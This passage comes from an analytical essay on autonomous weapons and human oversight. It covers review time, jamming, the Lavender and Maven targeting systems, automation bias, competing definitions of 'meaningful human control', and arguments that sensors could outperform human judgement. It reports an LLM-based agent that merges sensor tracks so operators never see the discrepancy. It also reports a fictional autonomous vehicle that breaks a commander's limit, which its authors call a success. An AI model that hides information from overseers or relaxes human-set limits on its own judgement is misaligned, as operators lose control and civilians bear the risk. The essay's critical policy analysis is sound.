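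Trsek, a US Air Force officer who had flown F-15s, also points out that fighter pilots often fire at aircraft 20 or 30 miles away that they can't see. They rely on radar signatures, transponder codes and flight paths, and he thinks software could compare these with the rules of engagement more reliably. He is probably right, but the comparison can still misidentify a friendly aircraft, as happened with the Tornado, when the transponder gives no reply and the flight path looks hostile. A person can help much more by calling someone who knows which aircraft are due home than by repeating the software's comparison.

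### A jammed or missing link

Extra seconds don't help if the drone's video or the pilot's command can't get through. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links of small attack drones, and a drone may also lose its link as it descends behind a hill or a building. Many drones therefore fail in the last few hundred metres. Developers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot locks onto a vehicle on the screen and a small computer keeps steering the drone towards it if the link breaks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Those round figures may be optimistic, but they explain the demand for terminal guidance.

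Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a vehicle 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres per second. If the link fails immediately, nobody can stop the attack in the 20 seconds before impact. A basic JDAM dropped from 30,000 feet falls for longer than that, and nobody can recall it either. The drone pilot has still chosen the vehicle. The remaining risks are that the tracker switches to another object or that an ambulance crew reaches the vehicle before impact.

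A drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target must either abandon the attack or find a target itself. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets autonomously. It also described the drone's computer, which is powerful enough to make this possible, but that is not evidence of how often the drone did so in combat, and the claim came from a country at war with Russia. Terminal guidance onto a target that a pilot has chosen is much better documented.

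Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on the subject, calls broken communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a drone that loses contact may be useless without it. The group adds that the risk of an unintended attack is also greatest then, because nobody can recall the drone. Both points are sound, but they don't settle what the drone should do. Letting it finish an attack that a person has begun gives up much less human control than letting it start a new one. If jamming caused a drone to switch from attacking approved targets to choosing its own, the enemy could in effect decide when the human operator stopped controlling the choice of target.

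Some Ukrainian and Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone until impact, and it can't be jammed. It also adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. But where it works, a force can overcome jamming and still leave the decision to the pilot.

### Too many decisions for each person

People can also run out of time when no single decision is urgent. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and each needs ten minutes of checking, ten people have to work without a pause to keep up. Five people can give each target only five minutes, unless they leave some targets waiting.

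The best-known allegations of this kind concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and the officers described the check as little more than confirming that the person was a man. According to the investigation, the army knew that about 10% of the people were marked in error.

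The army acknowledged having a database but said that analysts used it to cross-check intelligence sources, not as a list of people to attack, and that they had to examine each target independently. The army and the officers thus agree that software organised intelligence about individuals. The size of the list, the 20 seconds and the error rate come from the officers' accounts. These are detailed and broadly consistent, but outsiders can't check them against the army's records.

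If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and checking only a target's sex would have missed every man among them. Spending 20 seconds on each name would take about 206 hours. Ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work for 40 analysts. The weapons did not require a decision within seconds, as a missile 15 seconds from impact would. Some targets might have escaped during a longer check, but commanders can weigh that military disadvantage against the risk of killing the wrong people, and it doesn't show that review was impossible.

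The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage. ARI cites a March 2026 *Washington Post* report on the use of Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, in the war with Iran. The group says that analysts credited such software with a rate of strikes that people alone couldn't have sustained, and that the same operations produced documented targeting errors. ARI's support for its claims is uneven. It cites a podcast for the rate of strikes, and its statement that "recent reporting" shows faster targeting rests on an article from 2014 and a report from 2016, both of which predate the war.

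Senators sent the defence secretary a letter on 11 March 2026 asking about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties, according to Senator Tammy Baldwin's office. Mistakes in a campaign that used Maven were not necessarily caused by Maven. ARI says it is unclear whether analysts can properly assess the system's recommendations, a fair summary of the evidence it presents. For each failed strike, investigators would need to know what the software had proposed, what the analyst could see and how long the analyst had to review it.

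Software may also do work that a reviewer never sees. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, considers agents built on large language models, which could plan their own steps, redirect sensors and select which reports to rely on. In one of her examples, a radar detects a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracker detects one moving at 38. The agent treats these as the same vehicle and shows the operator one contact. If there were two lorries, the operator might never find out, even with an hour to study the screen.

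Davidovic argues that this makes human judgement ineffectual in the parts of the process where such agents work. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with them. Her argument is strongest if the operator sees only the finished picture. An operator who could call up the two original tracks, and had a reason to, would still have something to judge. But each such check uses up some of the time the agent saved.

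### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that because of this bias, putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested the effect with a simulated flying task. Some participants had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, participants who had it missed the event more often than those who didn't. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The participants were students, so the size of the effect may be different for trained crews. However, the Patriot case suggests that training can make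 the effect worse if it teaches people to trust the system.

Kahn and Michael Horowitz later ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or a computer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the computer's advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Education is therefore a promising remedy, though the participants were members of the public who faced no danger and whose decisions put no one's life at risk.

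Relying on a machine is sometimes reasonable. Kahn describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they do. That task is narrow, and engineers can test it repeatedly in nearly the same conditions. Conditions vary much more when the task is to judge whether a lorry on an unfamiliar road belongs to an army. ARI adds that software trained on examples can get this wrong without warning the operator.

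ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exemptions for urgent defences and waivers for commanders. A weapon flying at 100 metres per second would then have to recognise its target at least 1,200 metres away, including the earlier allowances for the link and for turning away. The rule might push designers towards better sensors or weapons that can wait. But it is weak protection against rubber-stamping. The Patriot crew had about a minute, the captain of the Vincennes had almost four minutes, and the Lavender officer gave each name 20 seconds. Planting known errors among the software's proposals and counting how many the reviewers caught would be a better test of their review than timing it.

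### What a lack of time justifies

When review is impossible, a force can let the weapon choose freely, restrict it beforehand so that most of its possible choices are acceptable, or not use it. Adams reasons from the lack of time to the first option. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, defends the second, arguing that limits set in advance on an operation and its targets can preserve responsibility and control even if nobody watches the weapon afterwards. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on the use of such weapons, likewise emphasises that people shape the mission through certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

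They reply to Adams that authorising an attack beforehand is itself an exercise of judgement. Any commander who sends a cruise missile to fixed coordinates accepts that the last human decision comes well before impact. Trsek extends this argument to weapons that choose their own targets. A senior commander could set a separate match threshold for each type of target, and would remain responsible for the added risk from lowering it.

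Trsek defines that risk as the probability of a wrong identification multiplied by its consequence. A 1% chance of killing two civilians in a lorry gives an expected 0.02 deaths. A system that might hit an airliner with 290 people aboard would have to be wrong no more than once in 14,500 engagements to keep the risk that low. This calculation makes the commander's choice explicit only if someone knows the error rate where the weapon will operate. The last section showed how much that rate can change from one road to another.

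A judgement made in advance also becomes less reliable as time passes. *Losing the Loop*, published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies in Washington, describes human judgement as moving into design and policy as autonomy increases, and identifies the loss of deliberation at the point of action as the biggest change. That loss is more serious when the facts can change quickly. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an empty search area at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one arrives is about 6% during a two-minute search and 63% during a 30-minute search. A commander who has just looked at the area can answer for the short search with some confidence, but would have to guess what traffic will arrive during the long one.

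Limits on time, area and type of target can justify an attack without a last-second review if they make the attack's likely results foreseeable. Phalanx can meet that test over open water, but a munition that searches for lorries across a province for an hour probably can't. If a commander can't find limits that protect civilians and still leave the weapon useful, the lack of time for review is a reason not to use it. The Defense Department's leaders reached much the same conclusion about LOCAAS before it had a link.

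The usual objection to requiring human review is that an enemy may skip it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* calls review potentially both a safeguard and, against such an enemy, a structural disadvantage. The objection is serious when machines are fighting machines, as in a missile attack on a ship, where waiting can lose the ship. It is much weaker when the target is a man asleep at home or a lorry parked outside a village, because an enemy's fast weapons don't shorten the time available to check who the man is or what the lorry is carrying.

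## What "meaningful human control" requires

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over attacks by autonomous weapons, and diplomats and campaigners soon adopted the phrase. The phrase covers concerns people had already raised during the bombing of Afghanistan. Critics had pointed out that an accurate bomb can hit the wrong target. Adams had predicted that fast weapons would leave no time for "meaningful human intervention". The bomb that hit Hamid Karzai's party in December 2001 had shown how heavily an aircrew relies on other people's data.

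### From the Afghan bombing to a new phrase

Supporters of autonomous weapons later claimed that such weapons would be at least as precise as existing guided ones. Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, calls that claim a red herring in *Magnifying human confusion*, her 2024 article for CERL, a University of Pennsylvania centre on ethics and law. She argues that a munition's autonomy cannot be inferred from its precision, since even an unguided bomb could behave autonomously. The critics of 2002 had similarly separated accuracy from the choice of target.

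The Italian academics Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose rules in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* to prevent the loss of human review that Adams predicted. The rules would limit attacks to the speed at which people can think and react, except in some defensive uses. Operators would also see the information behind a machine's recommendation and get an explanation for it. Something similar might have helped the B-52 crew who bombed Karzai's party.

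Most critics in 2002 blamed people's targeting decisions and the intelligence behind them. Herold, Conetta and Human Rights Watch all wanted people to decide differently, whereas later campaigners feared that no person would decide at all. Adams and Kosan wrote in 2001 about machines choosing targets, but neither took part in the dispute over Afghan casualties. The civilian deaths in that dispute are poor evidence for the later campaigners' argument, because people had chosen the targets.

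There is little documentary evidence that the earlier writers influenced the later ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Adams in a footnote for an earlier use of the expression, but they don't claim that Article 36 took it from him. CERL credits Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, with coining it, and Roff's history of the phrase doesn't mention Adams. The journal *Parameters* republished Adams's article in 2011, so Moyes could have read it, but for now the only evidence of influence is the resemblance. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits the phrase to two philosophers in Delft in one place and to Article 36 in another. The dates favour Article 36, because the philosophers' paper appeared in 2018.

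The link to later military experience is much better documented. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of automation bias, and the Royal Air Force's redesign of Brimstone as evidence that armed forces themselves dislike some choices that machines make. They cite neither Conetta nor Herold. Human Rights Watch took part in both debates, publishing a study of cluster bombs in Afghanistan in 2002 and a case against "killer robots" in 2012. Over that decade, its main concern shifted from how people used a weapon to whether people would choose the target.

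### What each version asks for

Moyes wanted human control over each individual attack. In the law of war, an attack is an act of violence against an adversary, a much smaller unit than a campaign or a day's operations. As CERL summarises his proposal, a person would need adequate information about the context of each attack and would have to take a positive action to begin it. The people who planned and carried out the attack would be accountable. Moyes chose this unit partly to limit how far and how long a weapon could act on one human decision. If a whole day of strikes counted as a single attack, a commander could satisfy the rule with one action at the start of the day.

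*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper Roff and Moyes wrote for diplomats in Geneva in 2016, lists what strengthens human control over any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works and the place where it will operate. People must act while their information is still relevant, someone or something must be able to intervene in time, and identifiable people must answer for the result. Control also extends beyond the attack, to design, testing and training before a war and investigations after it.

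The requirement for timely intervention is loose, because another system or process may do the intervening and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could therefore satisfy it in a weapon that no person could stop. The requirement for accurate information is very strict if read literally. The planners of the Amiriyah attack were wrong about who was in the shelter, so they would have lacked control, as would anyone whose attack was based on a mistake. It makes more sense to require information that a careful person would accept. By that standard, the attack on Amiriyah, which killed 408 civilians, may well have been under meaningful human control.

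Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from what armed forces already do. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), they complain that people sometimes judge future weapons against an idealised human control that has never existed in war. In a primer on meaningful human control a month later, they proposed three components. People should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful. And the weapon's testing and the operators' training should be good enough for people to control its use effectively. These components don't require anyone to be able to stop a weapon after launch.

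The Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replaced such lists with two conditions. "Tracking" means that a system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracing" means that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Liu and Xu explain that the conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

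A weapon can meet either the tracking or the tracing condition without meeting the other. Suppose an officer knows that a munition cannot tell army lorries from civilian ones and launches it over a busy road anyway. The tracing condition is met because everyone knows whom to blame, but tracking fails because the munition will not respond to the reasons for sparing a civilian lorry. A munition that reliably spared civilian lorries might satisfy tracking, but tracing would fail if nobody understood how it did so or when it would stop working.

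Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one formula that suits every weapon. They want human control to do three jobs: stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and property. How much control this takes depends on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

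1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, but a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and governments would have to agree on every exception. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on a known target, or for places such as deserts and the high seas when no civilians are there. Level 4 might be enough for defensive systems such as Phalanx. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the limits on space and time were so tight that the operator really chose the target. A weapon that loiters, learns or works in a swarm needs more human control, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

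They also reject a Dutch proposal that commanders can exercise control while planning an attack, an approach close to Ekelhof's idea of control spread across an organisation. They accept that the proposal has some use for planned attacks on known objectives. For targets that appear unexpectedly, or where civilians are present, they argue that it gives the weapon too much freedom after launch.

### The same four attacks under each version

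Two attacks serve as simple test cases. In the first, a pilot in clear weather holds a laser on a lorry until a laser-guided bomb hits it. In the second, Ekelhof's F-16 pilot drops a JDAM through cloud on a compound that staff have approved as a target.

The third weapon is Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Roff discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2014). People select its targets before launch. The missile can change course, navigate where enemy defences would defeat other weapons, and coordinate with other LRASMs. When it reaches a group of ships, it picks one by a method that was not public when Roff wrote. One of her colleagues called the missile autonomous because it selects and engages a target. Another disagreed because a person had already selected the targets. Roff thought both were right, since the first was talking about the choice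 of ship and the second about the choice of group.

In the last case, a munition without a radio link spends an hour searching a rural district for army lorries. The table applies each version to the four attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss weapons very similar to some of these, but most of the verdicts are inferences from what each version requires.

| Version | Laser-guided bomb | JDAM through cloud | LRASM | Hour-long search |
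|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes | Passes if information about the compound is recent enough | Passes if attacking the group counts as one attack | Fails, because nobody knows the context of each attack |
| Roff and Moyes | Passes | Passes if someone can still cancel while the information is relevant | Passes if operators can predict which ships it will choose | Fails on busy roads, might pass in an empty area |
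| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes if those responsible know enough to judge the attack lawful | Passes on the same condition | Passes only if they know enough about the whole area for the whole hour |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes while the operator can move the spot | Stops tracking changes at the compound after release | Passes if it would spare ships that people have reason to spare | Fails if it cannot tell army lorries from civilian ones |
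| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes, level 1 | Passes, level 1 | Passes, level 1, if people identified that specific group | Fails, level 5 |

The laser-guided bomb satisfies all five versions, at least when the pilot can see the target and understands what it is. The versions differ over the JDAM mainly because a bus full of visitors might reach the compound after staff approve the strike. For Horowitz and Scharre, a careful check before take-off may be enough. Article 36 could ask how long ago that check took place. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, there is a gap in control during the last half-minute, when the bomb will hit the compound whatever happens there.

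Who selects the target is only part of control, and a recent check can matter more. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the JDAM counts as level 1 because a person selected the compound and released the bomb. Their description of level 1 includes no separate duty to look again. If an autonomous weapon attacked the same compound under their level 3 exception, a person would first have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. The visitors might therefore be safer from the more autonomous weapon. The general duty to take precautions could still require a second look before a JDAM strike, but the scale itself doesn't.

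For the LRASM, much depends on how far the chosen ships can move before the missile arrives. Suppose the ships are 300 kilometres away and the missile flies at 250 metres per second. In the 20 minutes before it arrives, the ships could sail about 15 kilometres in any direction at 25 knots, so they could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 750 square kilometres. If there is one merchant ship for every 250 square kilometres of sea, about three will be in that circle. The area grows with the square of the flight time, so after an hour it would be nine times as large and contain about 27 merchant ships. Regular updates on the warships' position would shrink the area.

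A missile sent against a chosen group can thus gradually become one that searches an area, without any change in its hardware. Duck of Minerva asks how large a grid governments should allow, since a search area the size of the Pacific would make the human choice of targets almost meaningless. None of the versions gives a maximum size. Amoroso and Tamburrini come closest to setting a boundary. They accept a salvo of homing munitions that divide a specific line of tanks among themselves, because the order is detailed enough to leave no doubt that a human chose the targets. They do not accept a Brimstone that looks for targets inside a "kill box", even though its operator must believe the box contains targets to avoid wasting the missile. They admit that this is a borderline case.

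The hour-long search meets these requirements least well, but neither Roff and Moyes nor Horowitz and Scharre rule it out. The advance limits that Wood defends could work in a desert without civilian traffic, where a commander might be able to predict everything the munition could find. On a road used by farmers, the commander would have to predict an hour of traffic.

### Scharre's objection

A rule could require someone to see every target and be able to stop the weapon until impact. The laser-guided bomb would meet this rule, but the JDAM and most homing torpedoes and heat-seeking missiles would not. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre, who had helped shape American policy on autonomous weapons while working at the Pentagon, objected to this kind of standard. He argued that a standard that rules out a huge range of weapons nobody objects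 to almost certainly fails to capture what is new about autonomous ones.

Scharre's main example is a missile fired at an aircraft too far away for the pilot to see, so the pilot has to decide from radar data and other signals. Some missiles have no data on the target aircraft when they launch. They fly to a point in the sky, switch on their seekers and search for a matching target. The pilot keeps control by firing only when the intended aircraft should be the only ones the seeker can find. Nobody can recall the missile, but Scharre holds that a person has still chosen what it will attack.

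Roff replies that meaningful human control never meant physical control. In CERL's article, she points out that nobody has had absolute physical control of a weapon after release, from slings to nuclear weapons. She uses "human control" to mean the processes and rules that people create for using weapons. This defends her own version of the concept against Scharre, but some others who use the phrase do hold the view Scharre criticised. Roff acknowledges that some participants in the debate reject the idea of non-physical control altogether. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, likewise reports that some supporters of a total ban believe a person must keep a hand on the trigger.

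Amoroso and Tamburrini answer the objection by classifying most homing weapons as level 1 and allowing exceptions for existing defences. They also dispute the premise that nobody objects to weapons already in use, citing the original Brimstone. Roff and Moyes question more generally how far current practice, which has its own limits on human control, should set expectations for the future. An armed force may have used a weapon for decades without giving its operators enough information.

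Scharre's objection succeeds against a uniform rule that demands sight of the target and the power to recall the weapon. It is much weaker against Article 36's demand for an informed decision about each attack. Scharre himself distinguishes weapons whose targets a human selects from those whose targets a human doesn't. A pilot who releases the Sensor Fuzed Weapon knows which group of vehicles the submunitions will attack. The person who launches the Israeli Harpy, which circles over a wide area and dives on enemy radars, expects radars to be there but doesn't know which ones it will hit.

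That line depends on what the operator knows as well as on the machine. Scharre notes that the Harpy's seeker may work much like the one in an ordinary anti-radar missile, and that a Sensor Fuzed Weapon released blindly over an area would be selecting its own targets. Two identical weapons could therefore fall on opposite sides of the line. This makes moral sense but is awkward for an arms treaty, because inspectors can measure how long a munition flies but not what a pilot knew. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention a partial remedy that others had proposed, which would require governments to keep a record of each engagement and hand it over when there is evidence of a violation.

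### Human command in place of human control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who work at two Australian universities and RAND Australia, propose replacing "control" with "command". They define meaningful human control as direct supervision with the ability to intervene. They argue that this wastes the advantages of autonomous machines, because it slows decisions and depends on links that an enemy can break. They also find it paradoxical to buy an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy. Their definition of control is stricter than Roff's, which includes rules that people set before a weapon is launched.

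Their alternative comes from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine act as such a subordinate. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who made a more specific proposal. Her "advance control directives" would set out beforehand what a machine may do in various situations, and are modelled on the documents in which patients state what medical care they would want in future.

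In the authors' fictional example, a driverless vehicle must take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, which trade speed against the risk of being seen. The commander picks the middle one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and requires a report if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. When a fallen tree blocks the track, the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour. The commander approves once the message arrives. The authors treat this as a success because the vehicle broke a limit to serve the mission's purpose.

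This is reasonable for an ambulance, since the soldier might have died while it waited for permission. It would be much more dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a commander sends a munition to destroy rocket launchers and restricts it to one road to protect a village. If the link fails and the munition finds no launchers there and moves to the next road, it has also broken a limit to serve the mission's purpose, but that limit protected the villagers. Designers could separate limits that a machine may relax from those it may never relax. The commander would then rely on fixed restrictions, which are a form of control.

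Mission command also depends on human qualities in a subordinate. A lieutenant can understand why an order exists, refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, and face a court martial afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that some of the other principles apply only in part. They would place accountability with the military unit, and they argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because people decide to deploy the system. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain why such a chain may not be enough. A war crime usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a commander who gave a sensible order to an unpredictable machine may have had none of these, so a court could identify everyone in the chain without finding anyone guilty.

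Replacing "control" with "command" would make little difference to the laser-guided bomb or the JDAM, which have no initiative. The LRASM suits the idea of command well, because people name the ships and the missile works out how to reach them. The change would matter most for the munition that searches for an hour. A commander who had stated a purpose and some limits could claim to be in command of it throughout, even on a road where, under most other versions of the requirement, nobody would be in control of its attacks.

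### Whether the phrase survives because it is vague

Holland Michel argues that "meaningful" is too vague to be useful in practice. It can mean anything from a finger on the trigger to an engineer having written part of the targeting software years earlier, and he thinks a dozen years of argument between governments have only made the word emptier. He also considers it too passive, because a user could have a way to stop the weapon and never think of using it.

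The phrase's supporters admit much of this. Roff and Moyes write that "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to define the concept together. According to CERL, Moyes privately called it a "political concept", intended to bring governments to the negotiating table. Amoroso and Tamburrini list "constructive ambiguity" among the reasons for its success, since governments that disagree about autonomous weapons can all endorse it. They also say that people without technical training can understand it, and that it lets diplomats discuss what people should do without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins. Vagueness helped the phrase spread, but is probably not the only reason it has lasted.

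Holland Michel prefers "mindful" control, in which the user is present, attentive and aware of their own biases. He mentions that Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed "meaningful human deliberation" for similar reasons. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor who had been a US Navy fighter pilot, asks in its subtitle whether the standard should be "meaningful human certification". Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations group that discusses these weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some still defend the original phrase, including DiNapoli (2026) in *The End of the Loop*, whose subtitle calls for the Pentagon to exercise meaningful human control of artificial intelligence.

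Mindfulness would have been a good standard for judging the Tarnak Farm bombing, where the pilot had time and warnings but acted hastily. To encourage it, Holland Michel suggests that a weapon's interface could block approval for an attack until the user has checked through other sources that no civilians are near the target. But mindfulness doesn't make up for missing information, so even the most mindful pilot above the clouds wouldn't know about the bus, and a mindful commander couldn't foresee an hour of traffic.

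The terms "mindful", "command" and "context-appropriate" do not specify how old an operator's information may be, how large an area a weapon may search or how long it may search. A rule could set numerical limits, for example by requiring a check of the target area within the last ten minutes and limiting the search to five square kilometres. Such limits would be clear, but they would be needlessly strict over an empty sea and far too lax in a crowded town, and governments whose weapons exceeded them would have a reason not to sign.

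## Whether better sensing could justify replacing human judgement

Every version of meaningful human control treats a person's judgement as worth keeping. Yet people were exercising their judgement when they bombed refugees near Djakovica, civilians in the Amiriyah shelter and Canadian soldiers at Tarnak Farm. Supporters of autonomous weapons can therefore argue:

1. Whatever makes the fewest wrongful attacks should decide what to attack.
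2. Sensors can look later and closer than a pilot can, and they don't panic, so in some kinds of attack a weapon will make fewer wrongful attacks than a person.
3. In those kinds of attack, the weapon should decide.

Whether weapons really make fewer wrongful attacks is a factual question. Whether that would be enough to settle who decides is a moral one.

### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives an early and influential version of the argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He points out that a soldier who waits to be sure about a stranger may be killed, whereas a commander can order a robot to hold its fire and risk only the robot. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine more sources of information. They would feel no anger or fear, and they need not share the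 human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs, which he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner.

His evidence about people includes a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking noncombatants or damaging Iraqi property, and about 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

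These figures are disturbing, but they describe ground troops, many of them angry or exhausted. As far as anyone knows, the planners of the Amiriyah attack were neither. They acted on wrong information, and a machine with the same information would probably have attacked too. Arkin's argument is strongest for mistakes caused by fear, anger or self-defence.

Arkin's conclusions are also more cautious than the three-step argument. In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he wrote that robots could outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". He wanted them to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. If such robots did save civilians, he thought there might be a moral duty to use them. Until then he supported a moratorium, and he has said elsewhere that he would accept a ban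 if the robots could not reduce civilian casualties.

Others draw stronger conclusions. The military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher warn in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that a ban based on speculation could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that software can recognise targets without being tired, stressed or hungry. He adds that uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over a target longer, which leaves more time to be sure. That is a real advantage, though a person watching through the aircraft's camera would share it. He also claims that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate, because they select targets. This doesn't follow, since a weapon can select the wrong targets.

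### What the cluster munitions treaty accepted

Defenders of onboard sensing can point to a treaty that governments wrote to protect civilians. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which they adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c), printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), exempts a munition that meets five conditions:

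- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each "is designed to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good.

The stated purpose of the conditions is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the danger from unexploded submunitions. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the weapons research consultancy Armament Research Services, checks whether several weapons meet these conditions in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021).

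| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Single target object | Electronic self-destruction | Electronic self-deactivation | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155, a German artillery shell | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American bomb | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D, a Russian bomb | 15 | 17.3 kg | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |

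The Swedish-French BONUS shell also carries only two sensing submunitions, according to The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*, so it meets the condition on how many it may carry. Jenzen-Jones thinks some Chinese designs would most likely be exempt if they can deactivate themselves.

The SMArt 155 ejects its two submunitions high over the target area. Each descends by parachute and searches in a narrowing spiral with infrared sensors and millimetre-wave radar. Like a submunition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, it fires from above when it finds a match and destroys itself if it doesn't. The search covers 35,000 square metres, the area of a circle about 106 metres in radius.

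The treaty therefore did count sensing as a safeguard, but in comparison with the usual cluster bomb, which scatters bomblets that explode wherever they land. A submunition that fires only at something resembling a tank is a clear improvement. The exemption doesn't require the submunition to distinguish a military vehicle from a civilian one, and Jenzen-Jones reports that older models have only a limited ability to do so. It also sets no maximum error rate. It depends on what the designers intended, and Jenzen-Jones writes that by 2021 no army had used the SMArt 155 in combat.

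All three weapons in the table also meet the sensing condition, so sensing does not separate the permitted one from the two banned bombs, which fail the conditions on the number or weight of submunitions. Jenzen-Jones suggests that one of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's ten canisters, used alone, would fall outside the ban if each of its four submunitions weighed more than 4 kilograms. The limit on number applies to each munition, not to each attack, so 20 SMArt shells could legally deliver the same number of submunitions (40) as one Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

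Gunners still have to choose where to fire the shell, so the treaty is a stronger precedent for adding a sensor to a human decision than for replacing that decision, although the line between the two can be unclear. General Dynamics (2017) advertised the SMArt 155 to the American forces as very effective against targets with large target location errors. If gunners know only roughly where a tank is, the sensor can find it, but the area it searches may also contain vehicles they don't know about.

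### Fewer errors in which attacks?

Arkin wants robots to outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances". That condition is easy to miss when comparing overall error rates. The comparison would not meet it if, for example, commanders sent autonomous weapons mainly against tanks in open country and left most attacks in towns to human crews.

| | Attacks in open country | Wrongful | Attacks in towns | Wrongful | Overall error rate |
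|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 6.5% |
| Human crews | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 80 (10%) | 8.8% |

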